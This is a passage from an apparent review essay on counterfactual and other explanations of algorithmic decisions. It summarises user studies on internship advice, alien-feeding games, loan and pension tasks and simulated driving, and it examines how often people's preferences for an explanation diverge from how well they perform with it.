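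The comparison aids did little for understanding. Ten participants with the aids picked out the most feasible changes, compared with four who had the plain grid. The aids may therefore have helped people judge feasibility, but with groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. The aids also showed the expert's rating on every card, so participants may just have repeated it. That rating was the same for everyone, so it was another shared cost function.

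The experiment only compared showing one card with showing 23, so it cannot show how many are enough. In Yadav's simulations, small sets did nearly as well as large ones. If people also learn to read counterfactuals after seeing three or four, a short list might provide most of the benefit with fewer complaints. The experiment also can't show whether the options need to be diverse, because it did not vary how much they differed. Bove calls them "plural" instead of "diverse" for this reason.

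### Advice that conflicts with a timetable

Upadhyay and colleagues had participants recruited online act as career advisers to students whose internship applications had been rejected. Each student's CV rated four skills from zero to five stars, and feedback from a hiring manager explained the rejection. The adviser used this feedback to choose up to four courses for the student to take before reapplying. Each course added one star to a skill.

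Advisers had to get the student accepted, and to do so quickly, because the student was struggling to pay rent and risked eviction. The courses ran over three semesters, but most were not available every semester. The algorithm behind the manager's feedback had no information about the timetable or the student's urgency.

In the first two experiments, seven combinations of courses would get a student accepted. On some timetables, the student could complete any of the seven within two semesters. On others, only one could be completed that quickly, and following the explanation closely took three semesters. Advisers earned a bonus of five cents for a successful plan that took two semesters, one cent for one that took three, and nothing if the student was rejected again.

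Each experiment compared reason codes with one other kind of explanation, and every participant used both. After the researchers removed people who failed attention checks, 100 participants remained in each of the first two experiments and 102 in Experiment 3. The last column shows which format people preferred when asked at the end:

| Experiment and explanation | Students accepted | Semesters when the advice fitted the timetable | Semesters when it did not | Preferred by |
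|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 | 74% |
| 1: Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 | 26% |
| 2: Feature attribution | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 | 76% |
| 2: Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 | 24% |
| 3: Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 | 75% |
| 3: Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 | 25% |

The semester averages include only students who were accepted. Every successful plan took either two or three semesters, so the average gives the share that took two. In Experiment 1, about 10% of the successful plans based on a conflicting counterfactual took two semesters (average 2.90), compared with about 53% of those made with reason codes (average 2.47).

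A single counterfactual did not make success more likely, even though it described a combination that was certain to work. It gave a real but tiny advantage of 0.08 of a semester when the timetable fitted, but set the average accepted student back by more than 0.4 of a semester when the timetable did not fit.

Participants' comments help explain the difference. Most people with a counterfactual chose the courses it implied and paid less attention to the calendar. People with reason codes usually started with the most important skill, but if its courses ran too late, many moved on to the next one on the list. They could adapt the advice because the ranking showed other skills to work on, whereas the counterfactual gave only one complete plan.

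People followed the counterfactual despite having been warned. Everyone had practised both formats on an unfavourable timetable, and the software had prompted them to try again if their plan was rejected or too slow. The bonus also favoured taking a risk, because a quick success paid five times as much as a slow one. An adviser who cared only about the money should have abandoned a slow counterfactual for any quick plan with more than a one-in-five chance of success.

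### Why reason codes did so well

The reason codes in these experiments were probably more useful than the ones lenders send. The experimental codes listed the three most important skills in order of their weight in the model, which showed advisers where an extra star would count most. The official methods for lenders are instead based on the applicant's largest shortfalls, and a factor can be far below average without being the best one to improve.

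The task also hid the main weakness of reason codes, which is that they do not say how much a person needs to change. Every student needed at least three more stars and advisers could add at most four, so adding all four was sensible. The car buyer gets no such guide from her letter. The first experiment is therefore better evidence against relying on one counterfactual than for the letters that banks already send.

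Experiment 2 tested whether feature attribution, shown as a bar chart of how much each skill mattered, would improve on the less detailed reason codes. The chart made no significant difference to the share of students accepted, and on unfavourable timetables it led to plans that were slower, though only by 0.1 of a semester. The long bar at the top seems to have encouraged some people to keep adding courses in the most important skill even when those courses ran late.

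The difference between the chart and reason codes was limited to participants who said they enjoyed mental effort. They did worse with the chart, averaging 2.60 semesters compared with 2.45 with reason codes, while the other participants did about equally badly with both (2.66 and 2.62). The researchers suspect that those who enjoyed mental effort paid more attention to the lengths of the bars, which would mean that the extra detail misled them.

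### What a second counterfactual added

In Experiment 3, the advisers saw two counterfactuals side by side. One was the counterfactual from Experiment 1, and the researchers picked the other from the remaining successful combinations. They designed the timetables so that both options, only one, or neither could be completed in two semesters.

In Experiment 3, 88.1% of students were accepted with two counterfactuals, compared with 72.3% with reason codes, and the difference was significant for all three kinds of timetable. In Experiment 1, the success rate with one counterfactual was only 1.3 percentage points higher than with reason codes. This suggests that the second counterfactual helped, but no experiment compared two counterfactuals directly with one. The success rate with reason codes was also lower in Experiment 3 than in Experiment 1, so differences in participants or timetables may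 account for part of the larger gap.

Besides treating the second counterfactual as an alternative, some people compared it with the first to work out which skills the manager valued, then built their own plan. A set of explanations can therefore help someone who doesn't follow any of them exactly, a benefit that the formula for expected minimum cost leaves out.

The timetables on which exactly one option fitted are the most direct test of choice. On these timetables, accepted students took an average of 2.13 semesters with two counterfactuals and 2.34 with reason codes. About 87% of the successful plans based on counterfactuals were quick, so most advisers must have noticed which option suited the student. This 87% is well above the 62.5% accuracy that made a pair of options worth offering in the earlier numerical example.

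But this choice was much easier than most real ones. Advisers knew that time was the only circumstance that mattered, and they could read the number of semesters off a timetable on the same screen. The car buyer may know more about her own life than any adviser, but she would have to predict how hard it will be to get a raise or live with a cheaper car, because she can't look it up.

When neither option fitted, accepted students took an average of 2.95 semesters, so only about 5% of the successful plans were quick, compared with about 64% with reason codes. Some participants felt they had to follow one of the two counterfactuals, apparently mistaking two examples of what would work for a complete list. One wrote that the student would risk eviction whatever they did, although people with reason codes often found a quick plan on the same kind of timetable.

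### How often an option has to fit

Counting semesters only for accepted students gives an incomplete picture, because it ignores the students who were rejected again. A more useful measure for a student who is short of time is the chance of being accepted within two semesters. This can be estimated by multiplying the overall success rate for each format by its share of quick plans:

| Timetable | Two counterfactuals | Reason codes |
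|---|---|---|
| Both options fit | 88% | 72% |
| One option fits | 77% | 48% |
| Neither option fits | 4% | 46% |

These figures are rough because they assume that each format's success rate was the same on every timetable, and because the semester averages leave out participants who had no student accepted with one of the formats. That exclusion removed 23 of the 102 participants in the bottom row.

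The two formats performed almost equally, at 56% and 55%, when averaged over the three timetables, which were equally common in the experiment. Which format is better in practice depends on how often none of the options suits the user. If one option fits in some cases and neither fits in the rest, two counterfactuals produce more quick acceptances as long as the cases where neither fits make up less than about 41% of the total.

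Upadhyay and colleagues regard the conflicting timetable as the more realistic condition, because no algorithm can record every circumstance that matters to a person. Some circumstances will always be missing, but they may not usually rule out every option. The researchers controlled how often that happened, so we cannot tell from their results how common it is among real applicants. The many rejections in Choudhury's interviews give some reason for concern, although the interviewer kept raising the demands.

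A longer list is more likely to include an option that suits the user. If each option has a 30% chance of suiting someone, independently of the others, the chance that none does is 49% with two options and 17% with five. But options that depend on the same change, like DiCE's four suggestions for the LendingClub borrower, tend to fail together. This is a good reason to choose options that require different actions, even if people don't like variety for its own sake.

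The internship experiments did not test this reasoning. The researchers used only two counterfactuals to avoid revealing too much of the model. They also picked the second one by hand to suit the timetable they wanted, whereas a real system would have to generate its options without access to the timetable.

Speed also matters more to some students than to others. When neither option fitted, two counterfactuals still got more students accepted eventually. By the same rough estimates, they would be the better format in that case for a student who valued acceptance after three semesters at more than about 73% of acceptance after two. A student facing eviction would probably value the later place much less than that, but one who lives with their parents might not. The best format therefore depends partly on the student's urgency, which is also an unobserved need.

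The participants were advisers and could lose at most a few cents on any plan. A student really facing eviction would have more reason to search for a faster route, but might also be more afraid to leave a plan that was certain to work.

### Mixing better and worse outcomes

A set of explanations can also vary in direction. An upward counterfactual describes a change that would have led to a better result, as recourse advice does. A downward one describes a change that would have led to a worse result, as when a bank tells a successful applicant that it would have refused a larger loan. Together they show both sides of the decision boundary, so a mixture might teach people more about a model than either kind alone.

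*For Better or Worse* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) tested this idea with an online game about feeding aliens. In each of 12 rounds, players chose amounts of five plants, and a model predicted how much their group of 20 aliens would grow or shrink. Under a rule hidden from players, one plant helped only when combined with a small amount of another. After every second round, players got feedback on their last two choices. One group of players saw counterfactuals showing what would have been better, another saw what would have been worse, and a third saw one of each kind. A control group saw only its past choices.

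The researchers recruited 161 people and analysed the game results of 158. Players shown upward counterfactuals did best. They were significantly ahead of the control group from round 4, the downward group from round 7 and the mixed group from round 8. The mixed group was ahead of the control group in the last five rounds and the downward group in the last two. Players shown only downward counterfactuals did no better than those given no explanation.

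This experiment separates the effect of variety from that of quantity. Players in the mixed group got no more counterfactuals than the others, only a more varied selection, and the variety made them worse at the game than players who always got upward ones, because half of their feedback was of a kind that did not help. A loan letter with a fixed number of explanations has the same problem, since each option included for variety takes the place of one that might have been more useful.

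The mixture did not clearly improve knowledge of the rule either. When asked which plants mattered, the upward group gave 6.6 correct answers out of 10 on average, the mixed group 6.0 and the downward group 5.2. Only the difference between the upward and downward groups was significant. The control group scored 6.7, but many of its members answered "I do not know", and the analysis left those answers out. The groups did not differ significantly in how clear and usable they rated the feedback.

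All the players had the goal of getting more aliens. Someone who wants to know how secure their loan approval is may find a downward counterfactual more useful, so the result is better evidence for matching explanations to users' goals than for using upward counterfactuals in general.

### Repeating one pattern across cases

People who review many decisions may benefit from less variety in the explanations. Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, got this idea from dairy farmers who had tried a system that predicts illness in cows. When several similar cows had high cell counts, the farmers preferred to see the same healthy target for all of them, because it made a pattern in the herd easier to spot.

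The researchers tested the idea on 207 people, using a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Participants first made predictions for 40 people and saw the model's answer and a counterfactual after each one. They then made 40 more predictions without help. For one group, the counterfactuals for similar people had different targets, such as working 50 hours a week for one person and 62 for another. A second group saw the same targets repeated across each set of five similar people. A third group also got a hint that the person belonged to a set.

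In the final test, the groups scored 81.6%, 83.9% and 83.2% respectively. Warren and colleagues call the improvements "modest but definite", but the overall difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.84). They base their claim of improvement on a separate test for a rising trend across the three groups (p = 0.013). That test appears to compare the 40 questions instead of the 207 people, so it is weaker evidence that the result would hold for new participants. It also assumes that the group with the hint would do best, but that group's average was slightly below the second group's.

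Participants had scored about 80% from the start, which left little room for improvement. The experiment therefore weakly supports repeating a pattern, and it gives no sign that varied targets taught people more. It applies best to a bank clerk or a farmer with many cases to review. The car buyer has only one decision to understand and needs different ways to change it.

### Diverse explanations of a car crash

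Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, extended the argument for diversity to programs that learn sequences of actions by trial and error, such as driving a simulated car. If the car crashes, their method searches for alternatives to its last few actions that would have avoided the crash. It keeps several alternatives with different trade-offs, because some people would prefer the car to slow down and others to change lanes. On a simulated motorway, it found an average of 2.36 ways to avoid each crash, more than any of the five methods they compared it with.

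The researchers then tested the explanations on 60 people in two groups. One group saw which action to change and what the car should have done instead. The other saw only which action to change. After ten examples, participants looked at new crashes without explanations and tried to identify the action responsible and a way to prevent the crash:

| | Shown the alternative action | Shown only which action to change |
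|---|---|---|
| Identified the action | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Prevented the crash | 17.0% | 18.5% |

People who had seen the alternatives did no better, although they found the explanations more useful and felt more confident that they understood the car's behaviour. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that the task may have been too complex for non-experts, because they had to follow a chain of events instead of a single decision. The study had about 30 people per group, so it could also have missed a moderate benefit.

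The result is discouraging for the use of counterfactuals to teach people about such a system, but it is not evidence against offering several of them. Both groups' explanations came from the same method, and neither group was shown only one option, so the study could not compare a single option with a diverse set. The researchers also chose test crashes that only one alternative sequence would have prevented, so a participant who preferred changing lanes to slowing down could not act on that preference.

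## Whether people prefer the explanations that help them

In the first internship experiment, 74% of advisers preferred the counterfactual to reason codes, although it led to slower plans whenever it conflicted with the timetable. If the system had let advisers choose the format, most would have been worse off on those timetables. Menus of plans and methods that learn from users' choices assume that people pick what helps them. Several experiments have tested this assumption by measuring both how much people liked an explanation and how well they did with it.

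### Trusting one explanation and doing better with another

An early warning came from Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. Participants looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer, which was wrong for a quarter of the meals. For half of the meals, the explanation was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised. For the other half, it was four photographs of meals that the AI considered similar. These are the results for the 65 people who saw both kinds:

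| | Ingredient list | Similar photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by | 63% | 37% |
| Trusted more by | 65% | 35% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Most people preferred the list, but on average people caught more of the AI's mistakes with the photographs. The averages don't show whether the people who preferred the list were the ones who did badly with it. But if only the 37% who preferred the photographs had benefited from them, those people would have needed to improve by about 40 percentage points to produce the average difference of 15. So many people probably preferred the explanation that was worse for them.

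The preference lowered their overall accuracy only slightly, because the AI was usually right. On these figures, people would get about 73% of answers right with the list and 74% with the photographs. If the AI were wrong less than one time in six, they would do slightly better with the list. Whether the list is a bad choice therefore depends on the AI's error rate, which users often don't know.

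People's preferences also depended on their task. Buçinca and colleagues asked another 183 people to predict the AI's answers instead of giving their own, and 62% of this group preferred the photographs. The researchers suspect that people who have to study an explanation prefer the one that takes less thought, while people who can ignore it are impressed by the one that looks more competent. If so, designers who ask users for their preference during a demonstration may hear the opposite of what those users would say after real use.

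### Satisfaction without much learning

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) compared counterfactual and causal explanations. They had 127 people learn to predict whether an app would classify someone as over or under the legal alcohol limit for driving. A counterfactual explanation might be that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. The causal version was that he was over the limit because he drank 5 units. A control group saw only that he was over the limit. Each person practised on 40 cases with one of these three kinds of feedback, then made predictions for 40 new cases without help.

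| Average score | Counterfactual | Causal | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, both phases | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (sum of ratings) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust (sum of ratings) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

People with counterfactuals were clearly more satisfied and more trusting than people with causal explanations, but their predictions were not significantly better. They predicted about two more cases in every 40 correctly than the control group did. The more popular explanation was therefore at least as good as the alternative in this experiment, but people's ratings exaggerated its advantage. Warren and colleagues worry that when a popular explanation has no advantage at all, people could come to trust a system that they don't understand any better.

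Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, used the same app and a made-up one about chemical safety. When 177 people had to predict the AI's decisions, they again rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones but predicted equally well with both. In a second experiment, 173 people imagined that each case was about themselves and decided whether they would drive, or handle the chemical. Counterfactual explanations led them to match the AI's decisions more often than causal ones did.

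Here, the counterfactual explanations that people preferred also seem to have helped them on average. They improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points when it was safe to go ahead, but reduced it by about 8 points when it was not, which is when mistakes matter most. The same pattern would appear if counterfactuals only made people more willing to say yes, since that produces more right answers in safe cases and more wrong ones in dangerous cases.

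Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested an extreme case by making one of the explanations deliberately empty. They asked 189 Americans to decide at what age imaginary people should start claiming their state pension to receive the most money. After each of ten practice problems, everyone saw the best answer. One group also got a useful explanation of it, and another got a "placebic" one, which sounded like an explanation but contained no new information. Everyone then solved ten more problems without help, for a bonus.

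People rated the useful and the empty explanations as equally satisfying. But the group given useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than the group given empty ones, and earned more than both other groups. The empty explanations were no better than none, and errors with them were, if anything, slightly larger. A lender that judged its letters by customer satisfaction could therefore send letters that applicants learn nothing from.

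### Differences that ratings miss

Ratings can also fail to show that one explanation is better. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) compared two ways of generating counterfactuals, using the same alien-feeding game as in their experiment a year later on mixing better and worse outcomes. One group of players saw the smallest change to their choice of plants that would have led to a better result. The other saw only "plausible" counterfactuals, defined as those that matched a case in the model's training data. The researchers expected the plausible counterfactuals to teach players more because they were typical of the data.

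The opposite happened. Among the 74 people in the analysis, those who saw the closest counterfactuals had significantly more aliens in the last two of the 12 rounds than the other group. But the two groups gave almost the same ratings for how helpful the feedback was (3.70 and 3.64 out of 5) and how well they could use it (3.78 and 3.61). They were also about equally good at naming the plants that mattered. A designer who relied only on the survey would have concluded that the choice of method made no difference.

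The evidence is modest, since the groups did not differ significantly over the game as a whole, and the researchers had excluded 26 of the original 100 players, more of them from the plausible group. It is also weak evidence about loans, because players knew nothing about alien diets, so they couldn't tell a plausible one from an implausible one, and they could carry out any suggestion with a few clicks. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that small changes seemed more plausible to players because they resembled what the players had just done. A loan applicant has to follow the advice in real life, where a small change that no one could make would not help.

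The explanation that people found hardest to understand may have been the most useful in one loan experiment. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to approve or refuse eight loan applications. Some people got no help, some saw an AI's prediction, and others saw the prediction with one of four kinds of explanation: similar cases, feature attribution, an if–then rule or three counterfactuals. The AI was wrong about three of the eight applications.

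Participants rated counterfactuals as significantly harder to understand than feature attribution. The improvement in accuracy with counterfactuals missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance (p = 0.015, against a limit of 0.01) and became significant only in a follow-up analysis, so the claim in the paper's abstract that counterfactuals improved accuracy needs caution. In the follow-up analysis, the benefit was larger when the AI was wrong than when it was right, so counterfactuals may mainly have helped people resist bad advice.

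Cau and Spano also measured how much people enjoy mental effort, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition. The trait made no detectable difference to accuracy or to how difficult people found the task. In the internship experiments, people with this trait had done worse with a bar chart than with reason codes. A lender would therefore have little evidence for giving people more detailed explanations because they enjoy thinking.

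### What drivers preferred

Most of these experiments compared averages across people. Researchers need to measure how each person performs with several kinds of explanation to know whether a system should follow that person's preference. A group at Georgia Tech did this with a simulated self-driving car.

Their work followed a larger experiment, reported in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023), in which 231 people tried to predict how a car would behave on a motorway. Each person saw the car's decision rules as a decision tree, one of two versions of a text, or computer code. All four formats came from the same decision tree, so they differed more in presentation than in content. People rated text as more usable, but predicted the car's behaviour better with the tree.

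In the first of the two later studies, *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2024), 30 people directed a car through a simulated city with hidden roadblocks. At each junction, the system suggested a direction and explained why with a sentence, a decision tree or a feature-importance map, which highlights parts of the view. About 30% of the suggestions were the opposite of the right direction. Participants could spot these because the explanation mentioned something irrelevant, such as the weather or the radio. They completed three journeys with each kind of explanation, then ranked the three kinds.

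Participants clearly preferred sentences, followed by maps and then trees. They also accepted fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with maps, so the favourite was a good choice for the group as a whole. Trees took longer to read but led to the fewest mistakes in a row, perhaps because they made it easier to see what had gone wrong. Some participants said they had memorised the correct sentences, and there were only six, which may have made sentences look better than they were. The researchers used 47 sentences in the next study.

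People did not reliably do best with their favourite kind of explanation. Those who preferred maps, for example, did not perform best with maps. Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023) noted in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, an early report on 17 participants, that several people did worst with their favourite. But a person could meet at most about 18 wrong suggestions with each kind of explanation, and often far fewer, so some of these mismatches were probably due to chance. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a moderate link between preference and performance.

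### Balancing preference and performance

For the second study, Silva and colleagues built a system that adapts to each driver. It keeps two records for each kind of explanation. One is how often the driver says no when asked whether they would like more explanations of that kind, and the other is how often they take a wrong turn with it. The system converts each record into a penalty:

penalty = bad results × (all results / good results) / number of explanation types with any bad results

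It then chooses each type with a probability proportional to e^(−penalty), so types with fewer bad results come up more often. This gives one set of probabilities based on preference, P, and another based on performance, T. The system mixes them:

B = λP + (1 − λ)T

The weight λ depends on the risk of a mistake. A neural network, trained on earlier drivers and adjusted to the current driver, predicts which way the driver will turn. If it predicts the right direction with 90% confidence, λ is 0.9 and preference gets most of the weight. If it is equally confident in a wrong direction, λ is 0.1 and performance gets most of the weight.

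Suppose a driver has seen each type ten times. They like sentences but make the fewest mistakes with trees:

| | Sentence | Map | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the driver said no | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong turns | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Chance of being shown, by preference alone | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| Chance of being shown, by performance alone | 19% | 6% | 75% |
| Balanced, right turn likely (λ = 0.9) | 69% | 17% | 13% |
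| Balanced, wrong turn likely (λ = 0.1) | 24% | 7% | 68% |

The driver mostly gets sentences at easy junctions and trees at difficult ones.

Sixty people took part in the second study. Each drove three journeys with the balanced system and three with one of four alternatives, in varying order. Twelve people compared the balanced system with one that followed only their preferences, 12 with random explanations, 12 with sentences only, and 24 with a system that followed only their performance.

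The comparison between the balanced system and the one that followed only people's preferences is the most relevant to letting users choose. During the journeys, people gave more positive feedback to the system that followed their preferences, but they also accepted more of its wrong suggestions and took longer routes. Afterwards, their answers about how well each system had suited their preferences favoured the balanced one, though not significantly (p = 0.12). People may judge an explanation differently once they know how the journey went, so it is worth asking them again at that point.

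People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the balanced system than with random explanations, and felt that it suited them better. It did not differ significantly from the performance-only system or from sentences alone. Silva and colleagues conclude that it is no worse than the best single type, but 12 people are too few to show that. The study also found no sign that considering both preferences and performance worked better than considering performance alone.

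Even the positive results are tentative. Five of the paper's 20 tests across the four comparisons were significant at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one, so there is probably some real effect, but none of the five would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The method also requires information about the right turn to count mistakes, and a system with that information could simply recommend the turn. The researchers acknowledge that this information may be hard to get outside a simulator.

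### When a person's choice is the only standard

All these experiments had correct answers, such as whether a meal was fatty or whether a turn led to the goal or to a roadblock. If the car buyer would rather drive an older car than work longer hours, there is no correct answer to show that she is wrong. Her choice may be the only available evidence of what she values, and a designer who used a formula to override it would be replacing her values with their own.

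Participants in these experiments were also choosing or rating ways to present information to aid understanding, whereas the car buyer choosing between a raise and a smaller loan is deciding what to do. None of the experiments shows that people choose badly between plans for their own lives. The internship experiments came closest, but the advisers were planning for someone else, whose main goal they already knew.

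Preference matters even when there is a right answer, because people may ignore an explanation they dislike. For example, a decision tree that improves predictions in an experiment will not help a driver who refuses to read it. Tambwekar and Gombolay point out that perceived usability also affects whether people adopt a system.

A gap between liking and performance is therefore most worrying when the user is relying on the explanation to get a fact right. This divides the four kinds of unobserved need:

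| Need | What a choice can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | How much the user minds one change compared with another | How hard the change will turn out to be |
| Circumstances | A conflict with the user's life that they notice | A conflict that they overlook |
| Goal | Whether the user wants to reapply or to contest the decision | Whether the explanation they pick helps with that goal |
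| Knowledge | Very little | What the user has misunderstood or doesn't know to ask about |

The best reason to let people choose is that they can judge how hard each plan would be for them, but that difficulty also depends partly on facts. The car buyer knows how much she would dislike longer hours, but she may be wrong about whether they would bring in another $10,000. Choudhury's group predicted 80% of people's choices from their personal weights, which showed that the weights captured what people wanted at the time. Only a later follow-up could show whether the plans were as easy as people had expected.

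Whether people notice that a plan conflicts with their circumstances depends largely on whether they stop to check. A parent will probably notice that a plan requires evening shifts. But most advisers who received a counterfactual followed it even when the timetable on their screen showed that it would take too long. Asking about constraints before showing a plan, as Budde and colleagues propose, may catch conflicts that people overlook once they see a complete plan.

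Users can usually say what their goal is, but they may not know which explanation serves it. A loan applicant who suspects discrimination might choose a counterfactual explanation because it is clear and satisfying, although it can't show whether the model treats other people like her fairly. The lender may have little reason to correct her, since a satisfied applicant is less likely to complain.

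Gaps in knowledge are the hardest to find from people's choices, because they often can't tell that something is missing. The pension experiment shows this most clearly, since people were just as satisfied with explanations that taught them nothing. To find out whether the car buyer has understood her letter, the bank would have to ask her a question with a right answer, such as whether she needs to make all the suggested changes or only one.
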